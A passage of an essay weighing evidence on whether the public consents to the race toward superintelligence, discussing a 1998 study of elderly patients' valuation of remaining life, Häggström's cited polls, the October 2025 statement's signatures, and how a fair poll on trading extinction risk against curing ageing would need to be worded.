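The 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over provides some evidence of how old people value their remaining time. Most of the patients would trade very little of it for excellent health. According to Bostrom, the people who made decisions on the patients' behalf systematically underestimated this reluctance. When researchers questioned the surviving patients again a year later, the patients were willing to give up even less time.

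People this reluctant to give up time might also refuse to gamble with all the time they have left. But the patients weren't choosing a gamble, and nobody offered them extra centuries, so we can't infer from the study how they would vote. It does suggest that neither side should speak for old people without asking them.

Häggström says polls suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. He cites a 2023 article on Americans' opposition to AI smarter than humans and a 2025 article on British people's wish for stricter rules than their government planned. He doesn't give the wording of the questions or the number of respondents. People who want stricter rules could still want superintelligence. The 50,000 signatures on the October 2025 statement are weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll, because the signatories were self-selected.

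The wording matters because people may be answering different questions. Someone could oppose building superintelligence "before it is safe", favour curing ageing, and have no settled view about accepting a 10% risk of extinction to cure it 20 years sooner. To serve as a rough test of consent, a poll would have to put both dangers in the same question, use several levels of risk, and tell respondents plainly that experts disagree about which level is right. It would also need separate questions about the respondent's own life and humanity's future, since a person might accept a gamble with one but not the other.
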